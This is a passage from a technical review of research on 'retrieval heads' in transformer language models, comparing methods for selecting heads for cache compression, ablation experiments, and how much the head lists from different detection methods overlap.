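The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the next-token loss from the effects of the near-binary gates and the target share. Xiao and colleagues had found that training on every token of ordinary text worked worse than training on passkeys, so the next-token loss alone probably doesn't explain PruLong's success. The target share seems to matter, because when Bhaskar and colleagues tested gates at 70% streaming heads, those trained for that share did best on many of the tasks. PruLong still beat DuoAttention when trained for a different share. All these results come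 from a single model.

### Searching for a combination of heads

Ghaddar and colleagues argue in *BOSCH* that cutting one fixed ranking of heads at different points will not always give the best set. A head that seems to need only nearby tokens may become more important once other heads have lost access to distant ones, so the right selection can depend on how many heads stream. *BOSCH* therefore searches for a good set separately for each number of streaming heads.

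Qwen3-8B has 288 KV heads, and there are more than 10⁸⁵ ways to choose half of them, so the search needs shortcuts. It has three stages:

1. Working down from the top layer, it restricts some heads in each layer and records how much the model's score falls.
2. It assigns more streaming heads to the layers that tolerated this best.
3. It searches for the best set of heads within small groups of layers, starting with the most tolerant ones.

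To score a set, the researchers run 64 needle tests of 32,000 tokens each and count how often the model predicts the whole answer correctly. A search takes up to 14 hours on eight GPUs for the largest model they tested. The fixed rankings take less than an hour.

The table compares the search with six fixed rankings adapted from earlier work, using two Qwen3 models with half of their heads limited to the latest 1,024 tokens.

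| How the heads are chosen | Needle, 8B | Needle, 14B | LongBench, 8B | LongBench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in all heads | 99.1 | 99.6 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| Search (BOSCH) | 90.3 | 94.0 | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Share of nearby attention, weighted by effect on the loss | 89.3 | 93.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Share of nearby attention | 84.4 | 87.0 | 33.0 | 42.3 |
| Repeated random tokens | 82.4 | 88.0 | 29.2 | 45.6 |
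| Estimated share of nearby attention | 75.9 | 70.8 | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| Concentration of attention in few blocks of text | 71.6 | 68.6 | 33.7 | 39.7 |
| Distance to the most-attended token | 67.6 | 91.3 | 34.7 | 43.6 |

The search came first in every column, but its lead on needle tests was small. The best fixed ranking on those tests scales each attention weight by its estimated effect on the loss, so, like a gate, it takes the model's output into account. On LongBench, no fixed ranking was consistently best; the repeated-token ranking came second in the 14B model and last in the 8B model.

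Even the search lost 11 to 15 points on LongBench, whereas Xiao and colleagues reported no loss in Llama-3-8B at the same budget. This may be partly because BOSCH applies its limit of 1,024 tokens while the model reads the input, not only near the end. The models also differ, so the losses in the two papers are weak evidence of which selection is better. Ghaddar and colleagues didn't test DuoAttention or PruLong.

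Ghaddar and colleagues report evidence against a fixed ranking of heads. Of the heads that streamed when 25% of all heads did, 26% to 30% had full attention again when the share rose to 50%. Under a fixed ranking, all of them would have kept streaming. The researchers also swapped heads that had streamed only at 50% into the 75% selections, and the 14B model's needle score fell from 83.6 to 73.9.

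This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two searches at the same share might also choose different heads, and randomly swapping heads into a carefully chosen set would probably hurt too. Making both comparisons would show whether changing the share matters or whether many different sets work about equally well.

### Ranking heads by their weights

*Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) needs neither training nor example texts. It combines a head's key and query matrices into one matrix,

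M = W_Kᵀ W_Q

which determines how strongly a query at one position matches a key at another, leaving aside the effect of position. The singular values of M measure the strength of its separate matching directions. The method divides them by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and calculates the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ σₖ log σₖ)

If a head had four equally strong directions, its effective rank would be 4. If the first direction had 97% of the total strength and the other three had 1% each, it would be about 1.2. The paper's hypothesis is that a head with a few dominant directions attends to specific content anywhere in the text, while a head with many weak ones mostly uses nearby tokens. The method averages the effective rank over the query heads in each KV group and keeps full attention for the groups with the lowest averages in every layer.

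The table shows average LongBench scores with full attention in half of the KV heads.

| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 48.65 | 39.10 | 37.94 |
| Lowest effective rank | 47.55 | 38.78 | 34.95 |
| DuoAttention | 45.81 | 36.68 | 27.54 |
| Random | 30.89 | 29.53 | 25.57 |
| Highest effective rank | 23.31 | 21.45 | 23.52 |

The reversed ranking did worse than chance in all three models, which is strong evidence that effective rank contains information about which heads need distant tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on passkey tests also collapsed when heads with low effective rank switched to streaming first, but hardly changed when those with high effective rank did.

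The explanation is less convincing than the results. If a few dominant directions made a head retrieve, stable rank, another measure of how concentrated the singular values are, should have worked much better. In Llama-3.1-8B it scored only 32.46, barely better than random selection, while ranking by the overall size of M scored 40.05. Stable rank depends heavily on the single strongest direction, whereas effective rank takes more account of the weaker ones, so the useful information may lie in how the weaker directions are distributed.

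Leaving out position seems to matter little. A version of the method that includes RoPE ranked the heads almost identically, with correlations above 0.98.

The win over DuoAttention should also be treated with some caution, because in Qwen2.5-7B the heads chosen by gates did only two points better than random ones. That is surprising given how well gates worked in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Gates may work poorly on this model, or they may need different training settings. The model has only four KV heads per layer, each serving seven query heads, so a wrong decision about one KV head affects all seven.

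### Graded budgets and hybrid models

A head might need some distant tokens but not all of them. In *LKV*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore learn a separate cache budget for each KV head instead of dividing heads into two classes. The budgets must add up to a fixed total, and a second small network selects which tokens each head keeps. They report almost no loss on LongBench with 15% of the cache, and they attribute more of the gain to the learned budgets than to the choice of tokens. If this is right, some of the heads that a two-way split counts as retrieval heads may need only a modest amount of distant context.

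Learned gates are also used in models that mix two kinds of attention head while generating text. According to *Autonomy-of-Heads*, a 2026 method called LycheeDecode assigns each head a type using gates drawn from a HardKuma distribution, which, like PruLong's, can produce exact zeros and ones.

The term "hybrid model" more often refers to models that combine attention with recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models with two layers of each kind to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 blanks. The recurrent layers learned to retrieve first and came to do most of the retrieval. When the researchers froze those layers early in training, the attention layers quickly learned to retrieve instead. Without this freezing, gates on attention heads could be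 misleading, because they could all be low even if the model retrieved well through its recurrent layers.

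## Switching heads off

The attention scores described so far all imply predictions about what a model would lose without certain heads, and researchers test these predictions by ablation. They usually take a ranked list of heads from another method, disable the top ones together, and check whether this does more damage than disabling the same number of random heads. This takes only a few test runs, but it doesn't show what heads outside the list do.

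Researchers can also produce the list by ablation, disabling heads one at a time and ranking them by how much performance drops. This can find heads that no attention score would select, but it takes far more computing and can miss an important head if other heads can do the same work.

### Three ways to intervene on a head

The simplest intervention is to replace a head's output with zeros, so it adds nothing to the residual stream. Bayram does this while the model runs, without changing its weights. However, if a head adds nearly the same vector at every position, later layers may rely on that constant. Zeroing the head removes it and gives those layers inputs unlike any in training, so performance can drop by more than the loss of the retrieved information alone would cause.

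Gema and colleagues avoid this by replacing the head's query with its average. They average the queries within each of 50 tests and then average the 50 results. The head uses this one vector at every position, while its keys, values and output matrix stay the same. It still reads and writes, but where it reads no longer depends on the current position's own query. They describe the resulting attention as roughly uniform, but it may not be, because the keys still differ and one that matches the average query can attract most of the weight.

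Activation patching, which Feucht and colleagues used to find token-copying heads, inserts one head's output from a clean run into a corrupted one. In a needle test, the corrupted prompt has the needle missing or scrambled. Let m be the correct answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival in the corrupted run. Then

effect of head h = m (corrupted run with h patched) − m (corrupted run)

Suppose "Yuki" trails another name by 3 in the corrupted run and by only 1 after patching. The effect is −1 − (−3) = 2. The model still gives the wrong name, but the positive effect shows that the head's output carries useful information. Unlike LOCOS, patching accounts for everything later layers do with that output.

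Patching every head requires an extra run per head for each test. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so 100 tests would take 115,200 extra runs. Zeroing each head in turn requires just as many. Gema and colleagues report that patching takes about a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS, and they patched only two of their six models. Testing every pair of heads would take 662,976 runs per test, so researchers who want to disable a group of heads nearly always need another method to rank them.

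### Disabling the top heads on a list

Wu and colleagues masked increasing numbers of heads and tested the models on needles they had not used for detection. With the top 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50. Masking random heads did much less harm.

Masking more heads also changed the kind of error. Once the heads with copy scores above 0.4 were masked, the answers began to lose details. For example, a model might mention the sandwich but not Dolores Park. With more heads masked, the models increasingly invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

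They then gave Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 questions about news articles too recent to be in its training data. Masking random heads made no significant difference. Masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1%, apparently for two different numbers of masked heads. The drop shows that retrieval heads matter for questions about real documents, but the model kept at least three quarters of its score, so it can evidently do much of this task with its other heads.

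The results on reasoning are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues used MMLU, MuSiQue and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When the model had to answer at once, masking retrieval heads or other heads made little difference. When it reasoned step by step before answering, masking retrieval heads significantly hurt its performance, and when its reasoning was faulty, the model had often overlooked information in the question. They suggest that the model answers from memory when it answers immediately, but has to refer back to the text at each step of reasoning.

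That explanation doesn't fit MuSiQue well, because the paragraphs given to the model contain the answers. Two other causes may contribute. A model of this size probably solves few GSM8K problems without writing out its work, so it has little accuracy to lose. A long answer also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, as with the long identifiers in Lin and colleagues' test.

Bayram found larger drops in accuracy. Zeroing the 87 heads that the argmax proxy selected in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, and zeroing 58 heads in Qwen2.5-7B reduced it from 1.00 to 0.58. In both models, zeroing the same number of random heads from outside the list left accuracy at 1.00. The tests used inputs of up to 4,096 tokens and required all five characters of the code, so an answer with one wrong character counted as a failure. Qwen2.5-7B may still have retrieved the code more than half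 the time because the list missed some retrieval heads or because other heads took over from the zeroed ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The effect of masking depends heavily on the score used to rank the heads. Zhang and colleagues masked 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of the total. Masking the top heads by QRscore made the model fail needle tests almost completely, while masking the top heads by copy score did much less damage. This is surprising because they had used needle tests to find the copy-score heads and questions about chat histories to find the QRscore heads.

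One possible reason is that some QRscore heads locate the passage before copying begins, and many copying heads depend on them. Disabling one of these heads could do more damage than disabling a copying head, so a list whose heads cause more damage when disabled isn't necessarily a better list of the heads that fetch the answer.

A few heads can also matter in longer tasks. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) tests agents that receive records of earlier attempts in their prompts. Masking the top ten heads in Qwen2.5-7B, or the top five in Llama-3.1-8B, made those records much less helpful. Masking random heads had little effect.

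### Which list does the most damage?

Gema and colleagues compared several lists on 800 NoLiMa tests that they had not used for scoring. They measured ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an output shares with the correct answer and is 0 when the two share no words. With no heads disabled, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

| How the disabled heads were chosen | Top 5 disabled | Top 50 disabled |
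|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copy score on ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copy score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads gave scores between 0.358 and 0.402. The copy-score heads therefore mattered somewhat for these questions, but only when many of them were disabled.

Only part of the gap between LOCOS and the copy score comes from measuring what heads write. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by attention alone, using the same comparison with ordinary context, disabling the top 50 reduced the score to 0.148, which accounts for about half of the difference between 0.292 and 0.000. Measuring the output made a larger difference in Qwen3-32B, where the score was 0.077 with the LOCOS heads disabled and 0.346 with the attention-based ones disabled. In Gemma-3-27B, as described earlier, the order was reversed.

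Disabling the LOCOS heads also lowered scores on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa. LOCOS therefore probably selects some heads that matter for both kinds of test and some that matter mainly for the non-literal answers in NoLiMa.

On other tasks, which method's heads reduced accuracy most when disabled depended on the model. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy on MuSiQue from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, where the model has to track objects as people carry them from room to room, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20. But in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, disabling the copy-score heads reduced MuSiQue accuracy more than disabling the LOCOS heads did.

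BABILong showed the opposite pattern. Disabling the LOCOS heads reduced accuracy in every model, while disabling the copy-score heads slightly increased it in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Disabling the LOCOS heads was the most damaging in six of the 12 combinations of model and task. Ranking detection methods by NoLiMa alone would therefore be misleading.

### Why disabling one head can show nothing

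If the correct token's logit is 5 above the next-highest logit, and ten heads each contribute 1 to this lead, disabling any one of them reduces the lead to 4 and the answer stays correct. Disabling six reduces it to −1, and the answer is wrong. A test that disables one head at a time and measures accuracy would score all ten heads at zero, even though the model fails without them.

Switching off part of a head may not change accuracy if the task is so easy that the model can do it without that part. OLMo-2-7B already scored 1.00 on Bayram's task, and it still scored 1.00 when Bayram zeroed 16 of the 128 dimensions in each of the top 30 heads, one head at a time.

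Bayram therefore changed all 30 heads at once by zeroing the dimensions that RoPE rotates most slowly. These dimensions rotate so little over thousands of tokens that they can still help a head distinguish distant positions. Zeroing the slowest 16 reduced accuracy to 0.885, and zeroing the slowest 32 reduced it to 0.175. Zeroing 32 random dimensions instead gave an accuracy of 0.98. This experiment removes position-encoding dimensions, not whole heads, so its numbers aren't comparable with those from full ablation.

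The number of heads mattered just as much. The table shows how accuracy changed when Bayram zeroed the slowest 16 dimensions in different fractions of the selected heads.

| Model | Smallest group | Middle group | All selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.045 (30 heads) | −0.585 (51 heads) | −0.975 (101 heads) |
| Mistral-7B | −0.005 (30 heads) | −0.225 (60 heads) | −0.69 (97 heads) |

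In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the first 30 heads lowered performance by less than 5 percentage points, and changing another 21 lowered it by 54 more. The second drop may have been so large only because the first 30 heads were already impaired, so it doesn't show that the 21 lower-ranked heads are more important. A researcher who stopped at 30 heads would have concluded that these dimensions hardly matter.

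Measuring the logit lead instead of accuracy would reveal each head's contribution in the imaginary example. Making the task harder also helps. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of words paired with numbers and asked for the number paired with one of the words. With 20 pairs, the model's accuracy was 85.6%. It fell to 76% without head 22 of layer 16 and to 62% without head 24 of layer 17.

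Even on a hard task, switching off one head can fail to reveal its role if other heads do overlapping work. With *redundancy*, two heads already supply the same information, so removing one has little effect. With *compensation*, another head changes its behavior after the first is switched off, as when new heads began to copy in Lin and colleagues' token-by-token masking. A researcher could distinguish the two by recording the other heads' outputs before and after the ablation, since only compensation requires those outputs to change.

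Removing the spare heads makes single heads look much more important. Bick and colleagues removed the layers of Llama-3.1-8B after layer 17 and kept only one head in each of layers 16 and 17. This reduced model still scored 66.3% on MMLU. Its score fell to 24.4% without the head in layer 16 and to 25.6% without the one in layer 17, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

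The model also scored 25.6% with both heads switched off. Each head seems to account for all 41 points above chance, because neither helps on this task without the other. Single-head ablation can therefore understate a head's importance when other heads can replace it, and count the same points twice when heads work in sequence.

### Ruling out general damage

If performance collapses when heads are switched off, the model needs those heads, but perhaps not for retrieval in particular. The usual control is to switch off random heads, which is not always harmless. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos, 2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it was sure of a correct answer, and required a "yes" or "no". Masking 50 random heads made 15 of 400 replies incoherent, while masking the 50 heads with the highest copy scores made none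 incoherent.

The same experiment offers some evidence that retrieval heads are specialized. Without masking, the model said "yes" 315 times out of 400. This number fell gradually as the researchers masked up to 30 heads, about as much with random heads as with retrieval heads. So retrieval heads seem to have no special role in making the model stand by its answer.

Random sets of heads also differ, so a single draw may be unusually harmless or harmful. Drawing many sets, as Huang did with 1,000 in GPT-2, shows how unusual the damage from the chosen heads is.

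Retrieval heads may also be concentrated in certain layers, and disturbing those layers could be harmful whichever heads a researcher chooses. Bayram controlled for this by zeroing the same slow dimensions in an equal number of unlisted heads from the same layers. Accuracy stayed at 1.00 in OLMo-2-7B and fell to 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.31 for the listed heads in Qwen2.5-7B.

In Mistral-7B, this control failed. Changing half of the listed heads had an effect of only −0.14, but changing the control heads reduced accuracy to 0.00, and to 0.585 in a second run. When Bayram selected the heads by the teacher-forced copy score instead of the argmax proxy, changing the listed heads reduced accuracy to zero and changing the controls left it at 1.00. The first list had apparently left out necessary heads, which a comparison with unaffected text or with memory questions would not have revealed.

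To check that ablation hadn't simply broken the models, Gema and colleagues tested them on tasks they could do from memory. They asked which country a city is in, put 100 questions about popular subjects, and set simple sums. They combined the results in a dissociation score:

dissociation = share of retrieval score lost − share of memory score lost

Dissociation is the proportional drop in retrieval minus the proportional drop in accuracy on the memory tasks. If retrieval falls from 0.40 to 0.04 and accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the dissociation is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. LOCOS had the highest peak dissociation in all six models, which is good evidence that the models could still recall facts and do arithmetic after the ablation. But the questions were short, so they didn't test whether the ablation harmed other uses of a long input, such as keeping track of a story.

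Bayram's check on ordinary 4,096-token text addresses this better. Zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions in the top 30 heads raised perplexity by only 0.9% in OLMo-2-7B but by 10% in Qwen2.5-7B, so in Qwen these dimensions clearly matter for more than needle tests.

LOCOS selects heads that push the model toward the correct answer, so disabling them might lower the model's score even if they retrieved nothing. To address this objection, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores. They argue that these heads also contribute strongly to the answer, but from text outside the needle. Disabling up to 50 of them did no more damage than disabling random heads.

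This control is weaker than it looks, because a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the needle. With a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token context, a contribution of −1 to that logit from the needle lowers the score by 1, while the rest of the text would have to contribute 249 to have the same effect. If many of the lowest-ranked heads lower the answer's logit, disabling them probably wouldn't hurt performance. A better control would choose heads with a large positive contribution from outside the needle.

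### Finding heads by ablation

Bick and colleagues also use ablation to detect heads that the copy score would miss. In a multiple-choice question, head 22 of layer 16 gathers the words of each option into the line break at the end of that option. Head 24 of layer 17 then attends to the line break after the correct option, and the model answers "B". The second head's copy score would be zero here, because the head attends to a line break while the model writes a letter.

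This might help explain why Wu and colleagues could mask copying heads without much effect on immediate MMLU answers. They attributed those answers to memory. But choosing the right letter also requires retrieval from the prompt, and heads with low copy scores may have done that retrieval. The two studies used different models, so this is a guess.

The detector also selects heads that don't need distant tokens. Head 22 attends only within one answer option, so a small cache of recent tokens would usually be enough for it. The model can't retrieve the answer properly without this head, but a developer could still save memory by giving it a small cache.

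In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) applied the same idea to a whole model. They zeroed each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B, one at a time, and ranked them by how much accuracy the model lost on the word-and-number test. They then kept the top heads, replaced the rest with recurrent ones, and trained the new model to imitate the original. The table shows the new model's average score on five retrieval-heavy benchmarks as a share of the original's.

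| Attention heads kept | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2% |
| 5 | 88.3% |
| 10 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 95.8% |
| 512 | 98.2% |

Ten heads are about 2% of the total in Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ten of 336 heads were enough for 96.4%. Keeping four whole layers of Llama-3.2-1B, or 128 heads, gave between 89.3% and 98.3% depending on the layers, so the choice of heads matters.

These figures don't show that the original model retrieves with only ten heads, because the rest of the model could adapt during training and the recurrent heads can carry some information forward. Three of the 20 highest-ranked heads in Llama-3.2-1B are in the first layer, where they probably prepare information for later heads instead of fetching an answer. Bick and colleagues caution that larger models may have more redundancy and that their test may miss heads needed to combine several facts.

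The new model had less redundancy than a normal one. Researchers zeroed each of the 20 attention heads it kept, one at a time. For 11 of them, accuracy on the word-and-number test fell from about 99% to below 70%. Only five of the 492 recurrent heads had such a large effect.

### Do the same heads matter for other tasks?

*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) finds that heads' retrieval scores on one question-answering task are much more similar to their scores on other question-answering tasks than to their scores on citing documents in a summary. The study also patches groups of retrieval heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using randomly chosen *retrieval* heads as the control. This is stricter than using random heads of any kind, because it tests whether the particular group of retrieval heads matters.

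Tasks may share heads even when the heads' scores differ between tasks. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested this in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026), using eight tasks that required facts from companies' annual filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They ranked heads by QRscore for each task in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Then they disabled the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight. Within each model, accuracy also fell broadly across the other tasks, which suggests that the tasks share many heads.

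Broad damage could also mean that the ablation had harmed the models in general. To check this, Anand and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from a clean run, which restored much or nearly all of the correct answer's lost log-probability. Patching random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not, so the recovery depends on which heads are restored. Some recovery is expected, though, because giving disabled heads their normal outputs partly reverses the ablation.

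The results were less consistent between models. Disabling the heads for a given task often did a lot of damage in one model but less in another. After accounting for the number of disabled heads, the damage in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. The vulnerability of each task was more consistent, with 18% to 59% of the variation shared between models. Some tasks may leave every model with a small margin for error, so accuracy collapses whichever useful heads a researcher disables.

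## How far the methods pick the same heads

If disabling the heads on a list stops a model from retrieving, the list contains heads that the model needs for retrieval. But two lists can both pass this test and share few heads, so finding out whether two papers mean the same heads by "retrieval heads" requires comparing their lists directly.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the number of heads that two lists have in common. Jaccard overlap divides this number by the number of heads in either list. For two lists of k heads with s in common,

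Jaccard overlap = s / (2k − s)

If two lists of ten heads have five in common, half of each list matches, but their Jaccard overlap is only 5/15 = 0.33. Similarly, a Jaccard overlap of 22% means that 36% of each list matches, rather than 22%.

Either number should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of k heads from a model with N heads share k²/N heads on average. With 1,024 heads, that is 0.06 heads for lists of 8, one head for lists of 32, and four heads for lists of 64. For lists of 512 it is 256 heads, so long lists can overlap heavily by chance.

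Rank correlation compares the order of all the heads in the model, most of which are not retrieval heads. It can also be unreliable when many heads have the same score. In one of Bayram's tests, 86% of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly zero, so a rank correlation would have given little information about the heads that matter.

### Copy score and QRscore in Llama-3.1-8B

Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads in Llama-3.1-8B by copy score and by QRscore, which measures attention from the question to the relevant passage. The two top-32 lists shared 8 heads (a Jaccard overlap of 0.14), and the two top-64 lists shared 32 (0.33).

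Both counts are eight times what would be expected by chance, so the two scores are clearly related. But the top 32 heads by one score include only a quarter of the top 32 by the other.

The two lists share 8 heads in their top 32 and 32 heads in their top 64. They would share the same numbers on average if both methods selected the same 128 heads but ranked them in unrelated orders (32²/128 = 8 and 64²/128 = 32). Two counts can't prove that such a pool exists, but they are consistent with the methods roughly agreeing on which heads are involved and disagreeing on which are most important.

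### How well one method agrees with itself

Even a single method selects somewhat different heads from one sample to the next, which limits how much agreement to expect between two methods. The three QRscore samples described earlier produced top-64 lists with 51 to 53 heads in common in Llama-3.1-8B, and 50 to 57 in Qwen2.5-7B. The 32 heads shared by the copy score and QRscore in Llama should therefore be judged against a maximum of about 52, not 64. After subtracting the 4 heads expected by chance from both numbers, the overlap between the two methods is 28/48, or 58%, of QRscore's overlap with itself.

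This maximum is approximate because the copy score also has sampling noise. All three QRscore samples came from one dataset, and samples from different datasets would probably agree less.

Tran and colleagues ran a similar check on CoRe heads, which they select by comparing attention to the right passage with attention to wrong ones. They repeatedly drew two samples of questions and compared the top eight heads each sample gave for Llama-3.1-8B. The two lists shared an average of 6.5 heads with 100 questions per sample and 7.3 with 600. Using up to 1,000 questions did not increase the overlap further. Lists that differed usually did so by one head. The eighth and ninth heads have nearly equal scores, so a small change in the sample can swap them.

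### Other published comparisons

The table shows how many heads are shared between three kinds of list. The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues. The rest come from Tran and colleagues, who name the top eight heads by each score, so the overlap between copy-score and QRscore heads can also be counted.

| Scores compared | Model | Top 8 | Top 32 | Top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy score and QRscore | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 8 | 32 |
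| Copy score and QRscore | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | – | – |
| Copy score and QRscore | Mistral-7B | 1 | – | – |
| Copy score and CoRe | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| Copy score and CoRe | Mistral-7B | 2 | 19 | 35 |
| QRscore and CoRe | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 27 | 53 |
| QRscore and CoRe | Mistral-7B | 2 | 25 | 48 |
| Expected by chance | both | 0.06 | 1 | 4 |

Whether QRscore and CoRe select the same heads depends on the length of the list. In Llama-3.1-8B, their lists of 64 heads overlap as much as two QRscore lists from different samples. Their lists of eight share three heads, while two CoRe lists from different samples share about seven.

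Tran and colleagues consider the short lists more informative. In their tests on one dataset, re-ranking search results worked best with nine CoRe heads in Mistral-7B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, and adding lower-ranked heads often made it worse. But re-ranking gives every added head equal weight, so this doesn't show that the model itself can do without the lower-ranked heads.

The two papers' results also conflict. In Llama-3.1-8B, Tran and colleagues found that 16 of the top 32 CoRe heads are also copy-score heads and 27 are also QRscore heads. Since 16 + 27 is 11 more than 32, their copy-score and QRscore lists must share at least 11 heads. Zhang and colleagues found only 8 shared heads. At least one of the two lists must therefore differ between the papers, even though the model and the names of the scores are the same. This may be because Tran and colleagues calculated QRscore on search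 questions and Zhang and colleagues calculated it on chat histories.

Part of the agreement comes from the methods favoring the same layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the top eight CoRe heads are in layers 13 and 14, and so are five of the top eight QRscore heads. If both methods picked heads at random within the layers they favor, they would share 0.53 heads on average, over eight times as many as if they picked at random from the whole model. They actually share three, which is still well above 0.53.

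The next table covers two other comparisons. Bayram compared the argmax proxy, which checks whether a head's top attention falls on the needle just before the answer, with a teacher-forced copy score, which covers every token of the answer. Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS, which measures how much a head's output from the needle favors the answer, with activation patching. The list lengths marked "about" are estimates based on how many heads the argmax proxy selected in similar runs.

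| Methods compared | Model | List length | Jaccard overlap | Share of each list in common | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax proxy and copy score | OLMo-2-7B | about 87 | 0.47 | 64% | 8% |
| Argmax proxy and copy score | Qwen2.5-7B | about 59 | 0.22 | 36% | 8% |
| Argmax proxy and copy score, later run | Qwen2.5-7B | about 31 | 0.14 | 25% | 4% |
| Argmax proxy and copy score, later run | Mistral-7B | about 48 | 0.36 | 53% | 5% |
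| LOCOS and patching | Qwen3-8B | 10 | 0.11 | 20% | 1% |
| LOCOS and patching | Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 0.18 | 30% | 1% |

Bayram's two detectors both use attention to the needle in the same kind of test, but in Qwen2.5-7B they agree on only about a third of their heads. The fall from 0.22 to 0.14 in the later run may just reflect a shorter list. In OLMo-2-7B, about a third of the heads on each list are missing from the other, although the rank correlation of 0.54 suggests moderate agreement.

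The agreement between LOCOS and patching is even weaker than it looks, because both mostly select heads near the end of the model. If each had picked ten heads at random from the last seven layers of Qwen3-8B, the two lists would have shared two or more heads about 7% of the time. The overlap in this model is therefore only weak evidence that the methods agree on specific heads and not just on layers.

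None of these comparisons includes learned gates or induction scores. Llama-2-7B would be a good model for comparing gates with copy scores, because each of its query heads has its own KV head and therefore its own gate. However, Xiao and colleagues kept full attention in 256 of this model's 1,024 heads, and a copy-score list has only about 50. Even if all 50 were among the 256, the Jaccard overlap would be only about 0.20 (50/256). A more useful measure would be the share of copy-score heads that are among the 256, which would be about 25% by chance.

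### Does the score or the test data matter more?

Most pairs of methods differ in several ways at once. For example, the copy score and QRscore use different tests, measure attention at different moments, and score heads by different criteria. A few experiments change only one of these factors.

Tran and colleagues selected QRscore and CoRe heads with the same questions, so their lists differ only because of the score. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the score replaced five of the top eight heads. When they instead kept the CoRe score and replaced general search questions with questions about biomedicine, science, finance and fact-checking, the lists still agreed on at least six of eight heads. For short lists, then, the score mattered more than the subject of the questions.

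But in all of these datasets, the model reads a set of passages and then a question about one of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a list of heads would change with a needle test or a conversation.

Zhang and colleagues did make that change, but they measured how useful the selected heads were rather than how many stayed the same. They used the heads to rank passages in BEIR, a collection of search tasks.

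| Heads selected by | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy score on needle tests | 43.4 | 27.4 |
| QRscore on needle tests | 46.8 | 30.9 |
| QRscore on chat histories | 47.1 | 32.1 |
| QRscore on search questions | 47.5 | 31.9 |

Changing the score while keeping the same needle tests added about 3.5 points in both models, and then changing the data added about one point or less. On the chat-history benchmark, the data mattered as much as the score in Llama-3.1-8B. How much each change helps therefore depends on what the heads are used for.

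The input length used to select heads also matters a little. When ranking passages in 128,000-token inputs, Llama-3.1-8B heads selected at that length scored 67.2, compared with 63.9 for heads selected at 32,000 tokens. On the chat histories, the difference was only 0.4 points.

Task performance is an unreliable guide to how much the lists of heads overlap, because different heads can be equally useful. The three QRscore lists for Llama-3.1-8B, each made from a separate sample, differed by about a fifth, but their BEIR scores were all between 49.7 and 49.9.

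Unequal results are more informative, since disabling two identical lists of heads would give identical results. LOCOS differs from its attention-only control only in measuring the output, and disabling their top heads caused clearly different amounts of damage in four of six models, so measuring the output must have changed the list. The difference in damage doesn't show how many heads changed, because replacing a few important ones might be enough to cause it.

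### Averaging over different moments

Nearly every method gives a head one score by averaging over many tokens, which hides any variation between them. In *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) instead classified heads separately for each new token. They called a head local if at least 60% of its attention went to the first 16 tokens and the latest 112. In Llama-3-8B, some heads were local more than 95% of the time and others less than half the time. A third group switched between local and long-range attention from one token to the next.

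When heads are ranked by average attention, the rank of a head that attends to the relevant passage only at some tokens depends on how often the test triggers it. Suppose head A gives the passage 0.9 of its attention at three tokens out of ten and none at the others, while head B gives it 0.25 at every token. Head A ranks first, with an average of 0.27 against 0.25. In a test where only two tokens out of ten trigger head A, its average falls to 0.18 and head B ranks first, even though neither head has changed.

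Donhauser and colleagues also gave the model a long document and asked it to describe language models in a few sentences, which it could do without the document. Almost every head outside the first layer became local. A detector that used many such questions would give low scores to heads that matter for other questions.

The copy score and QRscore are particularly likely to differ on heads that switch, because the copy score averages over the answer's tokens and QRscore averages over the question's tokens.

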